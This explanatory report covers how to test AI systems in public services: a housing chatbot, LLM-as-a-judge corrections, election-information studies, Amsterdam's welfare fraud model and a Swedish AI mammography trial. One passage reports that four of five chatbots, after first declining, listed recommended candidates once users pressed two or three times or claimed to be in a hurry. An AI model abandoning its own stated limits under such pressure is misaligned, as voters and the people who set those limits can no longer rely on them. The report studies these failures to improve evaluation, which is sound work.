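Follow-up turns are harder to reproduce because an old exchange records the applicant's answers to a caseworker's questions, and the chatbot may ask different ones. A tester can start with the real first message and then answer the chatbot from a fact sheet about the applicant's situation. Similarly, each Oxford scenario described a person's symptoms, daily life and medical history in more detail than the task required. The agency should also recruit some people who resemble its applicants, since its own staff know too well how to ask a good question.

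These messages contain personal data. Before testing, staff should replace names, addresses and case numbers with invented ones. They should also change other details that could identify someone, as long as the right answer stays the same. An applicant's exact birthday rarely matters, for example, but her new age may need to stay on the same side of a limit in the rules. A message that describes an unusual illness in a small village could identify someone even with the names deleted.

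A contract should prevent the vendor from keeping the test messages or training on them. This protects applicants and keeps the test independent of the model, as Bean and colleagues did by writing new scenarios. Staff should adjust the chatbot's instructions using one batch of messages and test the chatbot on another, as with the sepsis alarm's threshold.

Experienced caseworkers should write the scoring rules before seeing any answers. The rules should state which facts a reply must include, which errors are dangerous, and when a follow-up question is the best response. They should also separate errors by their consequences. For example, asking for an unnecessary payslip wastes an afternoon, but giving a deadline later than the real one may cost someone a month's rent.

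Two caseworkers should then score the same answers independently. Simple agreement can be misleading when nearly all answers are acceptable. Suppose each caseworker accepts 180 of 200 answers, and they agree on 176 of the 200, or 88%. If they had accepted 90% at random, they would have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

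Kappa here is only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each caseworker rejected 20 answers, but only eight of those were the same. The agency should clarify its rules before using the scores.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a study of 16 ChatGPT models, ran each of 45 cases ten times per model, for 7,200 assessments. Repeating runs shows how stable the answers are, but ten runs of 45 cases still test only 45 different cases.

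The agency should also check whether errors are concentrated in particular questions, which average accuracy doesn't show. A chatbot that is right in 90% of runs may always fail on the same tenth of questions, which the agency could route to a caseworker. If it instead fails one time in ten on every question, no rule for choosing which questions to route would help.

### Grading by a second model

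Running 500 messages ten times each produces 5,000 conversations. A caseworker who spent three minutes on each would need 250 hours to score them. Many testers have a second language model do the scoring instead, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

The grader makes mistakes too, and testers can measure them. In this setting, sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The observed score is a mixture of right answers that it passes correctly and wrong answers that it passes by mistake:

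observed = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

Solving for the true accuracy gives the correction:

true accuracy = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula for language models. Statisticians also use it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

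Suppose the grader passes 90% of the chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. The true accuracy is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.50 ÷ 0.58, which is about 86%. For 1,000 answers:

| 1,000 answers | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 845 | 55 | 900 |
| Grader fails | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Total | 862 | 138 | 1,000 |

The difference of four percentage points means the chatbot gives 138 wrong answers rather than 100. The correction applies only to the total, so a caseworker would still have to read the 900 passes to find the 55 that are wrong.

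To estimate sensitivity and specificity, caseworkers grade a random sample of the answers themselves, without seeing the grader's verdicts. This sample is often too small. Among 200 answers, about 28 would be wrong. If the grader caught 17 of them, its measured specificity would be about 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.76. Across that interval, the chatbot's true accuracy could be between about 80% and 89%, even if the other two figures were exact. The 2025 paper also proposes a way to allocate the human grading that narrows the interval.

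*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor. If sensitivity were 0.7 and specificity 0.4, the denominator would be 0.1, and a one-point change in the observed score would move the corrected score by ten points. The agency would do better to improve the scoring instructions or have people do the grading.

Measuring a grader's errors on one chatbot and applying the same correction to another is also risky, because the second chatbot may write more fluently and its wrong answers may be harder to catch. Another method, also described in the 2026 paper, starts from human scores for the chatbot being tested. In its simplest form, if caseworkers accept 85% of a sample, and the grader passes 89% of that sample and 90% of all answers, the estimated share of all answers that caseworkers would accept is 85% plus the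 one-point difference between the grader's pass rates, or 86%.

### Testing the product that people will use

The company that runs a chatbot may add hidden instructions, web search and filters that block some answers to the underlying language model. Testers often bypass some of these additions by using the developer interface (API), which lets software send messages directly to the model. The Oxford trial used an API and showed participants its own chat window, so its results apply to the three models in that setting and not necessarily to ChatGPT as the public uses it.

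This difference became a public dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Some of the evidence came from a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the nonprofit's founder explains that the researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven chatbots and AI search tools.

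In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used the API. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

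If that comparison is sound, the interface does not explain Claude's errors. But Anthropic's objection was plausible, because chatbots have answered differently through APIs and consumer products before. In 2024, Proof News journalists put a handful of election questions to the consumer versions of chatbots they had earlier tested through APIs. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock answers that were not very informative but, unlike the API answers, were not inaccurate. Testing only the public products would have avoided the 2026 argument over the interface.

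If the housing agency builds its chatbot through an API, the chatbot may lack some of the protections on the vendor's own website. Good results for the public product would then be weak evidence of how well the agency's version works. The agency's final test should use the page applicants will see, with the same instructions, documents, search and filters, and include people using phones.

The test also has to continue past the first reply. In NPR's own test, all five chatbots initially declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts, four gave some voters a list, often after the user claimed to be in a hurry. The nonprofit also found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

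Anthropic and Microsoft told NPR that they had recently changed how their chatbots handle election questions. Anthropic did so by updating Claude's default instructions on its website, which a company can do without releasing a new model. An agency should therefore record the date and settings of every test and ask its vendor to announce changes. Because the vendor may not mention every change, the agency should also rerun a fixed set of questions every week.

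## Amsterdam's test of a welfare fraud model for bias

Amsterdam used subgroup analysis to look for bias while developing Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. The city gave its code and documents to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw and published the results in 2025. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city could not reproduce all its earlier figures exactly, so small differences mean little. Such a full record is still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little evidence exists about how public-sector systems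 behave in use.

Amsterdam had reason to be careful because of an earlier national scandal over childcare benefits. In 2019, the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed these benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) considers a discriminatory algorithm one cause of the scandal.

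### How the model chose applications

An Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, but an investigation could still delay money the applicant needed. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, find problems in a larger share of them, and prevent overpayments, which recipients have to pay back. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports a projection that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

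Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions staff can trace back to the inputs. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. The model could not refuse anyone a benefit, but a wrong flag could still put an innocent person through an investigation.

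The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Leaving such inputs out does not guarantee equal treatment. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, scored students' risk of falsely claiming to live away from their parents, using only their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the students of 2014 into three clusters. DUO's rules rated 50% of one cluster as high risk, and an estimated 41% of that cluster had a non-European migration background. In the cluster least often rated high risk, the figures were 3% and 10%. The government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

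### Why past investigations are a poor reference standard

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labeled to show whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn the same bias.

Perfect labels would still leave a gap, because nobody knows the outcome for people whom the city never investigated. Suppose two groups are equally likely to submit an unsound application, but caseworkers investigate group A only on strong evidence and group B on slight suspicion:

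| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsound applications | 50 | 50 |
| Investigations | 50 | 200 |
| Unsound applications found | 30 | 40 |
| Share of investigations that find one | 60% | 20% |

The true rate of unsound applications is 5% in both groups. But group B looks riskier if you count the unsound applications found, and group A looks three times as risky as group B if you compare the share of investigations that find one. More investigations of the same kind would not reveal the true rate.

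The city could estimate how many applications in each group are unsound by investigating a random sample, including applications that look sound. If it investigated 400 from each group, it would expect to find about 20 unsound applications in each, or 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3% to 7.6%. Checking every application the model flags and a random sample of the rest would take less work. Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,600 applications, and staff check 300 of the other 1,400 and find six unsound ones. They would estimate that the model missed about 28 unsound applications in total, although any number from 13 to 60 would fit the result.

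Holstege and colleagues studied DUO's records on 298,882 students but had true outcomes for only the 3,179 whom staff had reviewed. Without outcomes from random checks, they could compare how often the rules rated each group as high risk, but not how often those ratings were wrong. However, DUO had drawn random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used them to test the risk criteria in *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*.

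### The first test and the measures of bias

Amsterdam ran the trained model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag someone if they did not have Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

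The city ran the same kind of check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. One possible explanation for the reversal, still unproven, is that caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker suspicion, as with group B, so the past investigations included many sound Dutch applications. The model would then have learned to associate traits more common among other applicants with unsound applications.

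Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the original model, which work out as follows for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| Original model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 597 | 470 |
| Not worth investigating | 403 | 530 |
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Flags as a share of all applicants | 53% | 35% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those not worth investigating | 44% | 26% |
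| Positive predictive value | 67% | 60% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 18% | 14% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants whether fairness means flagging the same share of each group or wrongly flagging the same share of innocent people in each group. But if fairness means that flags are right equally often in both groups, it was biased against Dutch applicants, because 40% of their flags were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

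Amsterdam chose the measure in the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure is also practical, because testers need to know the outcomes only of flagged applications. When few applications are unsound, it is also close to an innocent person's risk of being flagged. In the table the two differ widely because about half the applications were worth investigating.

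No model that makes mistakes could satisfy all these measures with these base rates. Suppose a new model flagged 400 people in each group, and 65% of the flags in each group were correct. It would wrongly flag 140 people in each group, so it would also pass Amsterdam's test. But it would wrongly flag 35% of the 403 innocent people in the non-Dutch group and 26% of the 530 in the Dutch group.

To bring both risks to 30%, the model would have to wrongly flag 121 non-Dutch applicants and 159 Dutch ones. If it still flagged 400 people in each group, its positive predictive value would be 70% for non-Dutch applicants and 60% for Dutch ones. For that value to be 65% in both groups, it would have to flag 345 non-Dutch and 454 Dutch applicants. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

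Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A model that is badly wrong about one group can improve on every measure at once, even though it cannot reach perfect equality on all of them. The base rates are also open to doubt. Both are far above the 7% of people whom caseworkers normally flagged, and part of the difference between the two rates may reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate.

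### The reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to remove the bias against migrants by reweighting the training data, which means letting some past cases count for more than others. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse.

Suppose the data include 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, each group has a weighted total of 50 such cases. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, and the model is less likely to treat inputs associated with nationality as signs of risk.

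After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in positive predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and it did not try to correct the bias against men.

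In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and this time investigations had real consequences. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased in number and were barely more likely than before to find a problem.

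The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them. If so, the city had no direct comparison, and neither account of how the model compared with caseworkers is well supported.

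Investigations probably increased because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The model therefore probably overestimated the risk of ordinary applications and scored too many of them above the threshold of 0.56. A higher threshold could have corrected this.

The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, and may be partly due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 5, so there might be no real difference. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the interval would just exclude zero. The reference standard was also uncertain because city employees decided which flags were wrong. People who check a model's output may copy its bias.

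### Why subgroups need their own samples

A test large enough to measure a model's overall error rate may still be far too small to measure its error rate for a minority. In a random sample of 1,000 applications, a group that makes up 5% of applicants will contribute about 50. If the model gets five of those wrong, its error rate for the group is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval (exact binomial) runs from roughly 3% to 22%, so the model might be much more or much less accurate for this group than for everyone else. With 50 errors in 500 cases, the interval would narrow to between 7.5% and 13%.

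The city would need a random sample of 10,000 applications to get 500 from this group. It would do better to draw a separate random sample from each group that matters. To calculate the overall error rate, testers then have to weight each group's result by its real share of applicants, since otherwise the small groups would count for too much.

Combinations of traits make the problem harder. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model with less bias against migrants overall might still discriminate against migrant women, or those in certain postcodes. Australia's *Statement 23*, part of a government standard for AI, requires agencies to test performance across such combinations. But splitting 1,600 applications by gender, nationality, parenthood and whether the applicant is under 40 produces 16 groups averaging 100 applications. If the model wrongly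 flags one application in ten, a group of 100 will contain only about ten wrong flags.

Testers who examine 16 groups can also expect to find about one apparent bias by chance, even if the model has none. Holstege and colleagues therefore searched for suspicious clusters in 80% of their data and tested them on the remaining 20%. They also required stronger evidence when they tested more clusters.

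### Two readings of the outcome

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council later agreed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not meet its condition of preventing unintentional discrimination "with certainty". No test on a sample could have met that condition, because any result fits a range of error rates. A test could meet a condition that set a maximum gap between groups, or one that required the model to be less biased than caseworkers.

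Arguably, the testing worked. The city spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and found the problems within months. By contrast, DUO's rules were in use for more than ten years before anyone stopped them. Despite the results, Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

Some objections would apply even to a model with no measurable bias. De Zwart believes the city should never have built its model. He told the journalists that Amsterdam had followed every recommendation for responsible AI and still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, it may not be legitimate to use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had asked the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that only about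 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) adds that risk profiling undermines the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial.

Supporters of the model reply that people are biased too. Amsterdam went back to a process that, by the city's own analysis, was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". In October 2023 the city government told its audit office that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council,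 agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so.

This reply is valid against people who reject the model only because it is biased, since the alternative is biased too. It does not address the complaint that the city is too suspicious of welfare applicants, whoever selects them for investigation. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

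Random selection would avoid bias in choosing whom to investigate. DUO has used it since June 2023, when the education minister stopped the risk-based checks (Ministerie van OCW). But random selection would put many more innocent people through an investigation. If 3% of applications were unsound, Amsterdam would need about 33 random investigations to find one. Caseworkers would need two or three if their investigations found a problem 40% of the time. Random selection also has to leave staff no discretion over whom they visit. Erasmus Magazine reports that under the old system, DUO's inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when the students' risk rating was low.

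## Breast screening in Sweden with fewer human readings

Amsterdam apparently had no direct comparison between its model and its caseworkers. Researchers in southern Sweden designed a trial to directly compare breast screening with and without AI, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to one or the other.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram (breast X-ray), which is called double reading. They can recall her for further tests if they see something suspicious, and two radiologists can decide difficult cases together at a meeting. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads about 2,300 mammograms for each additional cancer found, and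 many countries are short of breast radiologists.

Double reading also misses cancers. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect it and the next scheduled screening. Researchers who re-examine the earlier mammograms find highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of these cases.

### What the radiologists did with the AI score

The MASAI trial enrolled women at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists switched on the marks only after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk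 unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to score 0.7% of examinations, which were meant to get ordinary double reading.

A radiologist therefore read every examination in both groups. The software never cleared a woman on its own, and radiologists made every decision to recall.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The recall and workload figures come from an earlier report by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

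| | With AI | Double reading without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | No |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 | No |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% | Yes |
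| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | No test reported |

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The number of readings fell by 44.2%.

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to many more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of 20% would be too much. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly rules out a 20% increase. Allegretto's news report, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, says that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the trial did not establish a decrease, because chance could easily account for a difference of that size.

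Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Because the researchers assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Apart from chance, the other 65 probably correspond to cancers in the control group that nobody has found yet. Some of those will be found at the next screening, though treating them earlier might have helped. Others might never cause harm, in which case finding them would lead to needless treatment. Finding either kind at screening raises the measured sensitivity.

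The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue, and the least dangerous kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100.

### Why the researchers tested the whole workflow

Running the software on old mammograms and comparing its scores with later diagnoses would have been quicker. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports such a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the images. Its specificity was slightly lower. These results are useful, but what happens to a patient depends on what radiologists do after seeing the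 output.

In MASAI, 7.2% of examinations in the AI group received a risk score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women. Even in the top 1% of risk, they recalled 38.9%. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the software put 490 in this top category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, 136 of whom had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have caused up to 354 false alarms instead of 53.

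A score can also change how a radiologist reads an image. The trial's designers intended this, expecting radiologists to look harder at images that scored 10 and to recall fewer healthy women with low scores. The risk was that radiologists would trust low scores too much, a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Earlier software that marked suspicious areas had disappointing results in practice. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which detection of non-invasive cancers rose 34% after such software was introduced, possibly by chance, while detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Such software also increased false alarms.

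Tests on old images have the same gap as Amsterdam's past investigations. If the AI flags a woman whom nobody recalled, testers have to count her as a false alarm unless a cancer appears later. In a trial, a radiologist can recall her and a biopsy can show whether she has cancer.

MASAI also used random assignment. A computer assigned the women to groups, and each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read, so the best readers were unlikely to end up mostly in one group. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, did not use random assignment, so its results may partly reflect which examinations radiologists chose to read with AI.

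However, the trial tested the scores, the marks and the instructions together, so it cannot show which of them led radiologists to the additional cancers. All the readings took place in one unit, with one AI product, one make of X-ray machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. Up to 35% of the women eligible for screening there have an immigrant background, but the researchers did not record ethnicity and so could not compare errors between ethnic groups. The trial also cannot show what would happen if no radiologist looked at the low-scoring images.

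### Leaving the lowest scores unread

Lång and colleagues counted the cancers that radiologists found at each score among the first 80,000 women, about half of whom were in the AI group. The last column uses their assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour:

| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | 100 hours |
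| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 33 minutes |

Three-quarters of the examinations yielded six cancers, so one option is to leave that group to the software. AITIC, a Spanish study of 31,301 women, examined this option with the same version of Transpara. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, radiologists would read only examinations that scored above 7. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this reduced the workload by 63.6% compared with ordinary double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or seven more women recalled for each additional cancer.

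The additional cancers must have come from images that radiologists read with AI support, so the total can rise even if cancers are missed among the unread images. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* gives an idea of how many might be missed. Leaving unread the 70% of those Norwegian examinations with the lowest AI scores would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found at screening, or 1.8%. That is one missed cancer for every 6,700 unread examinations. The same 70% included 625 interval cancers, but the two radiologists who read each examination had not detected those either.

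Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as the only initial reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). When the AI flagged an examination, two radiologists still discussed it before anyone recalled the woman. As in the Spanish strategy, people took part in the decision to recall a woman but not in the decision to clear her.

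### When a review is worth its cost

*Deferral* is a rule by which a system handles some cases and passes the rest to a person. To decide which cases a person should see, a hospital or agency needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the AI alone is wrong on a case
- q, the chance that the outcome is wrong after a person has reviewed it
- L, the cost of an error
- c, the cost of a review

Without review, the expected cost of errors is pL. With review, it is qL, plus c for the reviewer's time. Review pays when the second total is smaller:

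qL + c < pL, which is the same as (p − q)L > c

The value of human review depends on how far it reduces the chance of error. If an AI system is wrong in 30% of cases and so is the reviewer, review is a waste of money. Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones, so the chance of error with review (q) may even be larger than the chance without it (p). The effect of review has to be measured, as researchers have done in experiments with recruiters.

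Suppose the software would clear every examination that scored 1 to 9 if nobody read it. An error is a missed cancer, and p − q is the share of examinations in which a radiologist finds one. If a radiologist's time costs €150 an hour, each reading costs €3. Suppose missing a cancer at this screening costs €10,000 on average, including the harm to the woman.

For scores of 8 and 9, p − q is 0.0047, so a reading prevents an expected loss of €47. This is far more than €3, so a radiologist should read these images. For scores of 1 to 7, p − q is about 0.0002, so a reading prevents an expected loss of only about €2. On these figures, the hospital should leave these images to the software.

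The decision about low scores could easily change, because reading those examinations would be worth the money if a missed cancer cost more than €15,000. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on six cancers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from one in about 14,000 examinations to one in 2,300, so the break-even cost could be from €7,000 to €42,000. Larger trials could narrow this range. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a trial launched in November 2026 will involve nearly 700,000 women.

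In MASAI, the same reasoning applied to the second radiologist. Here, p is the chance of an error after one radiologist has read the images with the software's help, and q is the chance after a second reading.

The calculation so far leaves out false alarms. Among women who scored 1 to 9, radiologists recalled 404 who did not have cancer in order to find 36 who did. With separate terms for missed cancers (m) and false alarms (f), the rule becomes:

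(pₘ − qₘ)Lₘ + (p_f − q_f)L_f > c

If the software would have cleared all these women, it would have caused no false alarms, so the second term is negative and human reading is worth less than the simple rule suggests. At the top of the scale, the software would recall too many women, and radiologists prevent false alarms. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a scenario in which AI alone decides both the low-risk and the high-risk cases, reducing the workload by 49.7%. The 490 women in MASAI's top category are a reason to be careful about letting AI alone decide the high-risk cases.

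### Calibration and confident errors

The deferral rule requires probabilities, but a score is not necessarily a probability. Transpara's developer set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. A score of 10 therefore meant that an examination ranked near the top. In the trial, radiologists found cancer in about 7% of the women with that score.

A system is *calibrated* if the risks it assigns match how often cancer occurs. A hospital can check this by grouping women with similar assigned risks and counting the cancers in each group. Among 1,000 women assigned a 2% risk, about 20 should have cancer. If 60 do, the true risk is three times the assigned one.

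Bad calibration can make the deferral rule expensive. If radiologists miss nothing, the costs above imply that the hospital should read every examination with a risk above 0.03%. Suppose the software assigns a risk of 0.02% to 100,000 women whose true risk is 0.1%. The hospital leaves their images unread, expecting to miss 20 cancers, but misses 100. By the hospital's own figures, it saves €300,000 in readings, but the missed cancers cost €1 million. If the software overstated the risk instead, radiologists would read images that did not need reading.

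Good calibration is not enough, though. If about 0.7% of women have cancer, software that assigned every woman a risk of 0.7% would be calibrated but useless for choosing which images to read. A stated risk of 2% can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups, if the true risk is 1% for half of the women given that score and 3% for the other half.

The software can also lose calibration when it moves to a new site. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to adjust the threshold. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer of another system used 10,000 cases from each of two screening centres to choose a threshold that suited the local recall rate. Ten thousand cases are enough to measure how often the software flags someone. But if 7,000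 of them have low scores and one in 5,000 of those women has cancer, the centre can expect only one or two cancers in that group, far too few to check the lowest stated risks.

Even with perfect calibration, the rule will miss some cancers. Of 100,000 women with a true risk of 0.02%, 20 have cancer, but the software rates them all as low risk with high confidence and so sends none of them to a radiologist. Some of these cancers may be easy for a person to see. In Norway, both radiologists had given a suspicion score above 2 on a five-point scale to 12 of the 107 cancers in the lowest-scoring 70%.

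Random checks are a slow way to find such errors, since radiologists would have to read about 5,000 low-scoring examinations to find one cancer. A hospital can instead use a cancer registry to look for women diagnosed after the software cleared them. That costs less, but the hospital may have to wait two years for the results.

### Harms that are hard to price

A screening programme has to decide how much reading to pay for, whether or not it puts a price on a missed cancer. A third radiologist would probably find a few more cancers, for example, but programmes do not normally employ one. Many people will still object to setting a price, because a missed cancer can kill a woman and the €10,000 figure was invented.

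The Swedish researchers made a similar choice without using money. They weighed interval cancers against workload when they set their limit of a 20% increase in these cancers. At the control group's rate, that would be one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. AI-supported screening saved 0.92 readings per woman, so the limit is roughly one additional interval cancer for every 52 hours of radiologists' time saved.

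Hospitals can sometimes avoid putting a price on a missed cancer by comparing two uses of the same hours. Radiologists need 100 hours to find one cancer among the lowest-scoring images. If they could use those hours to examine recalled women sooner, the hospital could ask which use would do patients more good. This works only if the hospital moves the hours to other patients. If it cuts staff instead, it is accepting missed cancers to save money.

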